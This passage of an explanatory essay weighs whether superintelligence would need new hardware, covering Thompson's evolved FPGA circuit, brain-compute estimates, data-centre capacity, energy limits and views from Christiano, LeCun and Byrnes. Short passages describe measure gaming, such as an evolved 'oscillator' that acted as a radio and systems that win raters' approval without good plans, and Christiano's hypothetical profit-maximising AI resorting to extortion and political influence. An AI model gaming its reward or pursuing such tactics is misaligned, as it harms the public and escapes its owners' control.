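Dyson is probably right that no short description captures everything an intelligent system does, but it might still be possible to explain one well enough to predict, say, whether it will deceive people. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that intelligence is understandable in principle, partly because the brains that chipped handaxes could also design nuclear reactors, which suggests that a few general principles are at work. It allows that a particular system such as ChatGPT may have no short explanation. Dyson's loophole remains even if his law is false, because people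 might build an intelligent system without understanding it even if they could have understood it with another fifty years of work.

### What earlier builders knew

Steam engines are the usual example of a technology that was built before it was understood. Thomas Newcomen installed an engine to pump water from a coal mine near Dudley in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, though he still treated heat as a kind of fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put thermodynamics into something like its modern form around 1850. By then steam was powering mines, mills, ships and railways.

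But Newcomen's contemporaries already understood the force that moved his engine's piston. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli had shown that the atmosphere presses on everything beneath it. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of a pair of metal hemispheres, and teams of horses couldn't pull them apart. In 1690 Denis Papin described a cylinder in which steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, so that the atmosphere pushed a piston down. Newcomen's engine worked the same way, though it's unclear how much of this science had reached Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon.

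James Watt had more theory to draw on, though still no thermodynamics. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine at Glasgow University in the 1760s, he measured its steam use and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder. A spray of cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke. His friend Joseph Black had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that steam gives up when it condenses, which explained why a little steam could warm so much water. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

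Neither Newcomen nor Watt could calculate how good an engine could possibly be. Thermodynamics supplies the answer, as the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the efficiency limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. The formula also applies to engines that nobody has built, whatever their materials. Explanatory knowledge makes this kind of prediction possible. Builders of steam engines worked without the formula for more than a century, but they had considerable knowledge to guide them.

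Natural selection is a more extreme case, because it produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Organisms varied, some left more offspring than others, and over more than 500 million years this turned simple nervous systems into human brains.

Evolution produced intelligence, but an engineer can infer less from that than it seems about how difficult the process is. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must come from a planet where it did, so they would see one success even if evolution had failed on a trillion other planets. Octopuses and crows offer some reassurance, because their ancestors separated from the human line long before any of the three had large brains, and they still became good at solving problems. But an engineer can't wait hundreds of millions of years, and would want to know whether selection can produce something useful in weeks.

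### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, used artificial evolution to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose user can change its circuits by writing bits to its memory. The chip is a grid of cells, each of which can combine signals from its neighbours or pass them on. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with 18 bits controlling each cell. Those 1,800 bits allow 2¹⁸⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁵⁴², far too many to try one by one.

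The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The input was a square wave, which switches between a high and a low voltage, and the output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would make this easy, because the circuit could count ticks between one switch and the next. Thompson provided no clock and no outside components that could help with timing, and many people thought the task couldn't be done under those conditions. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

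A desktop computer began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and measured the output voltage. Apart from some calibration constants, the score was:

score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it picked parents, favouring those with higher scores, usually spliced two together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Then it tested the new population and repeated the process. Over 5,000 generations, this comes to 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, or just over two weeks of testing. Thompson estimated that the whole run took two to three weeks, and he worked on a different project during that time.

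The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts for both tones, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By 650 the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone. Around generation 1,400 the output changed to strange waveforms that were mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer." By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which didn't affect the score because it depended on the size of the difference, not its sign. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100.

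To find the working parts, Thompson had a program hold randomly chosen cells at a constant value and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so by the rules of digital design they couldn't affect it, but holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. In one cell, the result of the logic wasn't used anywhere, yet holding that cell constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

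### Heat, and a different patch of silicon

The circuit was sensitive to temperature, as one would expect if it depended on such effects, but less so than retellings often suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which the population had evolved, centred on about 31 °C at the chip's case. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the faster tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the slower tone produced stray pulses.

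Temperature mattered because the circuit could keep time only by the physical behaviour of its components. At its usual temperature, its output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kHz, although the evolutionary tests had used only two frequencies.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best depended partly on the original silicon, and its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but the population was varied enough to include another that worked perfectly there.

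Separate chips differ too. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature, so that only those that tolerated the differences would score well. He later built an apparatus, the Evolvatron, to expose circuits to varied conditions as they evolved.

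### How much later analysis explained

After long study, researchers explained most of how the tone circuit works. It responds to the length of a single pulse, which is how long the input stays high. When a pulse begins, the feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 billionths of a second. Nothing further seems to happen until the pulse ends. Then, within 200 billionths of a second, the circuit settles on the correct output for a pulse of that length. The researchers checked the power consumption, probed the internal signals and built a detector for very brief signals, but found no activity during the pulse that could have been measuring time.

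The researchers could follow what happens after the pulse ends. One section of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. Other sections turn this difference into a steady high or low output, a step the researchers could reproduce in simulation. They also explained the unconnected cells, which lie next to the paths of important signals and slightly change those signals' delays. But they never established how the oscillating section retains a trace of the pulse's length. The effect vanished both in simulation and when they rebuilt the circuit from separate chips. One guess was that a tiny, unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or drains during the pulse.

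A circuit with feedback can work for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently, which a five-second test would not reveal. Although the researchers did not know how this circuit measures time, they concluded from their analysis that it was very unlikely to change in this way, because each pulse forces its logic back into a known state before anything odd can build up.

This line of research then stalled. Whitley and colleagues say this was because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and newer FPGAs had secret or encrypted configuration formats. Other researchers blame the difficulty of scaling up the experiments. Work resumed after engineers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the tone experiment on that kind of chip and again produced a working circuit. *Using evolutionary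 computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) set out to evolve clockless circuits on a hobbyist's board within hours to days.

The method can also work without a chip of logic gates. *Evolution in Materio* describes how researchers evolved a similar discriminator, for tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, in a physical material, though some of their attempts failed. They needed a way to adjust the material and a way to measure its response, but no theory of how it computes. A lack of theory therefore wouldn't by itself keep people from using an unfamiliar substrate.

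### Choosing what to measure

Like the steam builders, Thompson knew more than the story of a self-made circuit suggests. He knew what each configuration bit controlled and that no combination of them could damage the chip, so he could safely let a program try any configuration. He also chose the goal and designed the score, which took more than one attempt. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, failed. A slight improvement can change the average voltage without crossing the threshold, so a score based on the average can reflect improvements that a threshold test misses. Without the calibration constants, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output received a small score, and the population got stuck there.

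Selection let Thompson build a circuit without understanding how it worked, but only because he could state exactly what he wanted and measure it thousands of times a day. A slightly wrong measure can produce something useless. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that the researcher Layzell was evolving to oscillate at a chosen frequency. The winning circuit worked as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and feeding that signal to the measuring equipment instead of generating its own. When Whitley and colleagues scored an oscillator by counting its pulses over one second, the evolved circuit produced about the right number, but at irregular intervals.

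An engineer can spot both faults on an oscilloscope. But if an AI system is running a company or advising a government, the effects of a bad decision may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it was bad. Fisher and Severini describe economists who separate easy tasks for AI from hard ones on roughly these grounds, with management and design among the hard ones. They quote Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when there is no good information about the desired outcome, most training data will come from what people do in similar situations, and a system that learns this way won't do better than they do. This is a serious objection to the idea that selection alone could produce superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to outperform people even at tasks where nobody can measure success.

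The history of the brain suggests that developers might train a system on problems with checkable answers and find that it also improves at problems without them. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more offspring, not those with more skill at engineering or mathematics, but abilities that developed for other reasons later proved useful for both. Nobody can say in advance how far a system's abilities will carry over, and Acemoglu's argument would still apply wherever they don't.

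Developers can also ask people to judge the results, since it's often easier to recognise good work than to produce it. This works well for a computer program that either passes its tests or fails them, but less well for a long-range plan, because judges can reward only what looks good to them. A system can therefore earn their approval without producing a good plan, much as Layzell's circuit reached its frequency without oscillating.

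Another approach is to restrict what the search can produce, so that people can check the product without understanding the process behind it. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) replaces evolution with a trained neural network that configures and repairs circuits. The network recovered more than 99.99% of the time from patterns of flipped bits up to five times larger than any in its training. Thompson's circuit exploited stray physical effects, but these circuits settle into ordinary logic gates, so engineers can prove mathematically that they meet a specification. Engineers can write such a specification for a circuit that adds two numbers, but nobody has written one for a system that gives good advice.

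## Whether established hardware is powerful enough

Thompson's program tested 250,000 candidate circuits to find one that could tell two tones apart. Developers who train neural networks also use repetition in place of understanding, and every repetition takes arithmetic. If superintelligence needs more arithmetic than digital silicon chips can supply, its builders will have to look for a new substrate. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much arithmetic it needs. Researchers make a rough estimate from the human brain, which has general intelligence and runs on about 20 watts.

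### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a branching fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse works much like a weight in an artificial network. One way to estimate the brain's computing power is therefore to count the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and multiply by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate each arrival.

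Carlsmith (2020) made this calculation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* after consulting more than 30 experts. The unit is the FLOP (floating point operation), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

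Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on how often neurons fire. Earlier estimates often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Bostrom's 1998 essay did so and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. But spikes use energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough for its neurons to average only 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

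The range of 1 to 100 FLOP is more of a judgement. A single addition might be enough, because a spike mainly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP for complications, such as the way this effect changes over time. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for computing when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same total range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He guessed that learning would fit within this range and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little.

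Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computation required. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, which suggests it would take 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use far more arithmetic, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith made a similar estimate from networks that classify images, but described some of its inputs as "very made-up."

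All of these figures are uncertain because neuroscientists don't know which details of the brain matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a simplified model to 10⁴³ for one that simulates individual molecules.

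A computer could match what a brain can do without copying how the brain does it. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge in town is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his work, concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10%.

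### What that takes in chips

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is still the standard unit for comparing AI hardware, though its share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below a tenth by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Largest AI Data Center*, a method note from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Eight bits is coarse, but Carlsmith guesses that it is precise enough for imitating synapses, which seem to hold only a few bits each.

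On paper, one H100 can do about twice as much arithmetic per second as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. The table shows how many H100s a builder would need to meet each of three possible requirements. It assumes that each chip draws its maximum power of 700 watts and costs about $30,000, its price in August 2023.

| FLOP per second needed | H100s | Power for the chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
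| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | $30,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 51 | 36 kilowatts | $1.5 million |
| 10²¹ | 505,000 | 354 megawatts | $15 billion |

The top row understates the hardware needed, because programs often get less than half of a chip's maximum speed and also need memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synaptic strengths would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the synapses in a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. An artificial network might need fewer numbers than a brain has synapses, but memory could well be a tighter limit than arithmetic.

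Companies now own far more chips than even this would require. In late May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data centre had the computing power of 760,000 H100s, the largest total it had observed at one site:

760,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

Epoch projected that several sites would reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, Prometheus has enough computing power to match 1.5 million brains. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Prometheus could match 15,000, and if it takes 10²¹, one and a half.

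A superintelligence has to do much better than one brain, though, and spare computing power won't achieve that if the program is the obstacle. The simplest way to use that power is to run a human-level system faster or to run many copies of it. Vinge called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed could replace a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

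### Running a mind and training one

Builders also have to create the software, and training it usually takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

If a network could learn as efficiently as a person, training it to an adult's level would take about as much arithmetic as a brain does in its first thirty years. For a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP, which Prometheus could do in roughly ten minutes at full speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, Prometheus would need about 18 hours, and if the brain performs 10²¹, it would need 20 years.

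Trained systems have often needed much more experience than people do. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, learned from about 5 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day would take nearly 1,400 years to play that many. A person also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knows how to measure that inheritance in FLOP. The case that established hardware can run a brain-like system is therefore stronger than the case that it can train one, though faster and more numerous chips make up for a lot of inefficient learning.

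### Which chips the laboratories use

The leading laboratories train and run their models on established hardware. Google reported that it trained its Gemini 2.5 models on TPUs, accelerators it designs itself. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with American export rules.

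These designs move data and divide the work differently, but all of them are digital silicon. So is the hardware at the biggest sites in Epoch AI's data, which Epoch describes as GPUs or custom chips such as TPUs. Those sites' users include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so today's models have reached their current abilities without a new substrate.

### Ten orders of magnitude

In August 1992, the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge's 1993 essay, the participants disagreed about how powerful the brain is. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the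 hardware of 1992 might have been short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

The fastest supercomputer of 1992, NEC's SX-3/44, managed about 20 billion FLOP per second on Linpack, a standard benchmark that solves large sets of equations. Multiplying by ten billion gives:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Prometheus exceeds this target more than seven times over. It would still pass if the starting machine were Thinking Machines' own CM-5, which led the first TOP500 list of supercomputers. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* lists the CM-5 at 59.7 billion floating-point operations per second, which would raise the target to 6 × 10²⁰.

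This comparison overstates Prometheus's power, however, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and the AI figure is for 8-bit ones. China's LineShine holds the Linpack record at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), which is about 1% of the lower target. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 64-bit multiplication needs about as much circuitry as 64 multiplications at 8 bits. On that basis, Prometheus's AI figure converts to around 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 64 bits, which is short of the lower target by a factor of eight or nine. At the recent rate of doubling, the largest data centre would close that gap in about two years.

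The 8-bit comparison is probably more relevant, since neurons are noisy and nothing suggests they compute to 64 bits. But if single neurons are as powerful as that minority suspected, the usual reasons for thinking 8 bits is enough may not apply. Even on the most pessimistic view Vinge reported, silicon is now somewhere between slightly ahead of the brain and about a factor of ten behind it. Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if this view was right, but the fastest supercomputers have become about 300,000 times faster since 2001.

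### The least energy a computation can use

Silicon can't go on improving forever. A limit that applies to any material comes from Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Most logic gates destroy information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so anyone who sees a 0 can't tell which of the other three input patterns produced it. Landauer argued that erasing information in this way must release heat:

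minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an 8-bit operation, about 120 million times the minimum, although each operation erases many bits.

Carlsmith used the same principle to check the brain estimates. A computer that ran on the brain's 20 watts and erased one bit per operation could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. Matching the brain could require more than this, because in theory a machine can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. But several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the true requirement was far lower.

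Chips will run into practical limits long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated those practical limits for the kind of silicon logic in use today. A transistor operating at the minimum energy would often flip by accident, so reliable switching takes at least ten times as much energy, and perhaps several hundred times. Each operation also takes many switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth change state each time. Control circuits add to that, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

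The wires between transistors also use energy, and in modern chips they seem to use most of it. Sending a signal means charging a wire up to the working voltage:

wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Smaller transistors save energy by allowing shorter wires. Lowering the voltage saves even more, since halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. But at very low voltages, a switched-off transistor lets through almost as much current as one that is on, and logic gates begin to produce errors. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed that voltages could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1.

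A simulation drew random values from each of these ranges. Its central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the H100's longer numbers. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way. Energy efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the central estimate in about 21 years, or by the mid-2040s.

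The brain's efficiency depends on how much computing it does. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, about 18 times as many as an H100. Silicon with the full 207-fold improvement would then be about 12 times as efficient as the brain. But if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it is already more efficient than these chips could ever become, and would be a natural example of a better substrate.

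The limit applies only to chips that compute digitally, with electric charge, and lose nearly all of their switching energy as heat. Ho and colleagues left out circuits that recover this energy, optical and analogue hardware, and chips that compute inside their memory. Engineers have described all of these, so even a builder who reached the limit would have these alternatives to try first.

### Arguments that silicon cannot do it

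People who doubt that silicon is enough may mean that it cannot produce a superintelligence, or only that doing so would cost too much. A cheaper chip or a better program might solve the cost problem, but if silicon cannot produce a superintelligence at all, the case for a new substrate becomes much stronger.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that digital computers cannot do everything a brain does. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can still see that such statements are true, so their thinking can't just be rule-following. He concludes that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has proposed that this process involves quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny tubes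 within cells.

The mathematical part of this argument has a gap, because Gödel's statement is sure to be true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician who unknowingly followed rules could not be certain that they were. The physical part also faces a serious difficulty. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the delicate quantum states it relies on would break down in the warm brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons operate over thousandths of a second. Carlsmith cites Tegmark among the critics and bases his estimates on ordinary computers. Programs on ordinary chips also now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. This doesn't refute Penrose, who could reply that rules are well suited to finding proofs, but it leaves less for the special physics to explain.

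If Penrose is right that the brain relies on a physical process no computer can simulate, a machine that matched the brain in every respect would need hardware that used the same process. This would be the best support available for the idea that superintelligence requires a new substrate, but nobody has shown that such a process exists.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to talk of intelligent software. Bennett argues that a program is only a pattern until hardware interprets it, and that the same pattern could do something else on different hardware. Bennett compares the idea of a software mind to Descartes' belief in a soul that controls the body from outside.

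Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always prefers the simplest explanation of what it has observed. Researchers once thought that AIXI set an upper limit on intelligence. But they measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the machine that runs it. When an agent has to act as well as predict, a bad choice of machine can ruin its performance, so AIXI isn't the best agent in any absolute sense. He proposes a definition of intelligence that includes the agent's body and surroundings, and argues that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists had supposed.

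Bennett is right that software does nothing by itself, but engineers already get a network to behave almost identically on different makes of accelerator. A company needs a program and a chip that work well together, not a program that would be intelligent on every possible machine. The limits he describes also apply to anything with a body, including people, and his theory doesn't rank silicon below living tissue.

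### Arguments that it would cost too much

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that very human-like thought will have to run on something very like human tissue. The principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation assumes unlimited time and memory, he points out, and real machines have neither. A computer that takes a century to work out what a brain does in a second hasn't matched the brain in any useful way. Kelly adds that brain-like tissue would be expensive to build, and that the closer it came to a real brain, the more sense it would make to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

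Whether established hardware is powerful enough depends on how much of the brain a machine has to copy. A common estimate for simulating every spike is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which about 500 H100s could supply. Simulating individual molecules would take an estimated 10⁴³ FLOP per second. This would be impossible in practice, because even a perfectly efficient computer that erased just one bit per operation would need more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

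But a superintelligence doesn't have to think like a person. Kelly expects large AI systems on silicon to have minds unlike ours, and compares them to aircraft, which don't flap their wings. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that silicon will cheaply reproduce a human mind, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can outperform one. The comparison with having a child also overlooks that each person needs a couple of decades of upbringing and education, whereas a company can train a network once and copy the weights as often as it likes.

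Electricity is a more immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November at the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40% to the hardware's power use. Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The largest site in its data for 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would need more than twice as much power as New Carlisle.

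Getting enough electricity to one place is harder than paying for it, because power stations and transmission lines can take years to build. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at American industrial rates, a tenth of the price of the chip. A power shortage could delay a large training run or limit how many copies of a system a company can run. It wouldn't rule out the system itself unless the system needed far more computing than the brain estimates suggest. New Carlisle already has enough power for the 505,000 H100s in the bottom row of the table.

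But if a superintelligence needed a thousand times more than that, or 10²⁴ FLOP per second, H100s would draw about 350 gigawatts. That is roughly three-quarters of the electricity the United States uses on average, and no company could supply it. Silicon at the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues estimated would need less than 2 gigawatts. A more efficient substrate would then be extremely valuable, but it would have to arrive before silicon became efficient enough.

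## Whether the surprise could lie in the software

A data centre of familiar chips can run any program that fits in its memory, including one nobody has written yet. A forecaster could therefore be right about the substrate of the first superintelligence and still fail to foresee how it works. A researcher might discover a learning method quite unlike today's, or thousands of ordinary AI systems might organise themselves into something more capable than any of them. In either case the unforeseen-substrate claim would be wrong, because the chips would be standard. But the known-technology claim would also be weakened, since it covers methods as well as hardware.

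### AGI without new ideas

It's also possible that no new method is needed. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), described "prosaic" AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly what people can do. Prosaic AGI would involve no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would use the kinds of learning methods they already had, with far more computing power and a lot of adjustment.

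Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years compared with approaches that required people to understand how to think.

Christiano expected builders to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. This works when someone can calculate the reward. His example was an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. It might make cheaper goods than any human firm, but it might also find that extortion and political influence are profitable. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its computers and its reward. People want many things from a company that don't appear in its accounts, and nobody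 knew how to express those as a number.

In 2016, a programmer could write code that might become superhuman at a measurable task, given enough computing power, but nobody could write even a first attempt at code that would make the system do what its owners really wanted. Christiano thought building prosaic AGI wouldn't necessarily help solve this second problem. The builders would learn which network layouts and training tricks worked best, but the alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on these details. He saw this as a reason to start alignment work early, because researchers already knew roughly what the system would look like and had little to gain by waiting.

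One reader objected that a trained system doesn't have to be trying to get reward. Reward only strengthens whatever internal processes came before it, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system with the right aims. Christiano accepted the point about reward but replied that people still wouldn't know which rewards to choose. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, were more pessimistic than Christiano and thought nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper theory of intelligence. He found this overconfident, since it would require ruling out every technique anyone might invent.

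Developers have since trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a technique that Christiano helped to develop. People can use ratings to express wishes that nobody could write as a formula, but raters make mistakes, so the technique has only partly solved the problem of specifying what people want. A superintelligence built this way would be made entirely of familiar parts, but its builders would still lack a reliable way to align it.

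### The case against present methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the recipe is missing something important. He has called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, and he left Meta to start a company that is pursuing a different approach. One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and the model can never recover. Then:

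chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't recover, so it doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and goes back to fix it.

LeCun also compares what children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

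16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information and that machines need to learn how the world behaves by watching it and acting in it. But people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent with far less of this data, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. Unlike a model trained only on text, they still touch things, move around and learn what their actions lead to.

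His alternative is a "world model", a network that predicts the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form, without filling in every pixel. A planner then searches for the actions with the best predicted results. This would be a real change of method, but the parts would still be neural networks running on the same accelerators.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sharper break from current AI. He argues that language models owe most of their ability to imitating what people have written, whereas the human species invented language, mathematics, science and industry with nobody to imitate. He takes this as evidence that the cortex runs a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. He thinks the algorithm would need surprisingly little hardware, and that once someone got it working, AI based on it could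 go from unimpressive to superintelligent with little further research.

If Byrnes is right, a new algorithm running on familiar chips could produce a very large surprise. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 can do enough arithmetic to match a brain, and companies already own millions of them. Anyone who tracked AI by counting data centres and megawatts would get no warning, because the algorithm would run on existing machines. An undiscovered algorithm is as hard to test as an unimagined substrate, but Byrnes's idea has more support because brains show that some physical system can learn in this way. They don't show that its method is simple, or that anyone will find it soon.

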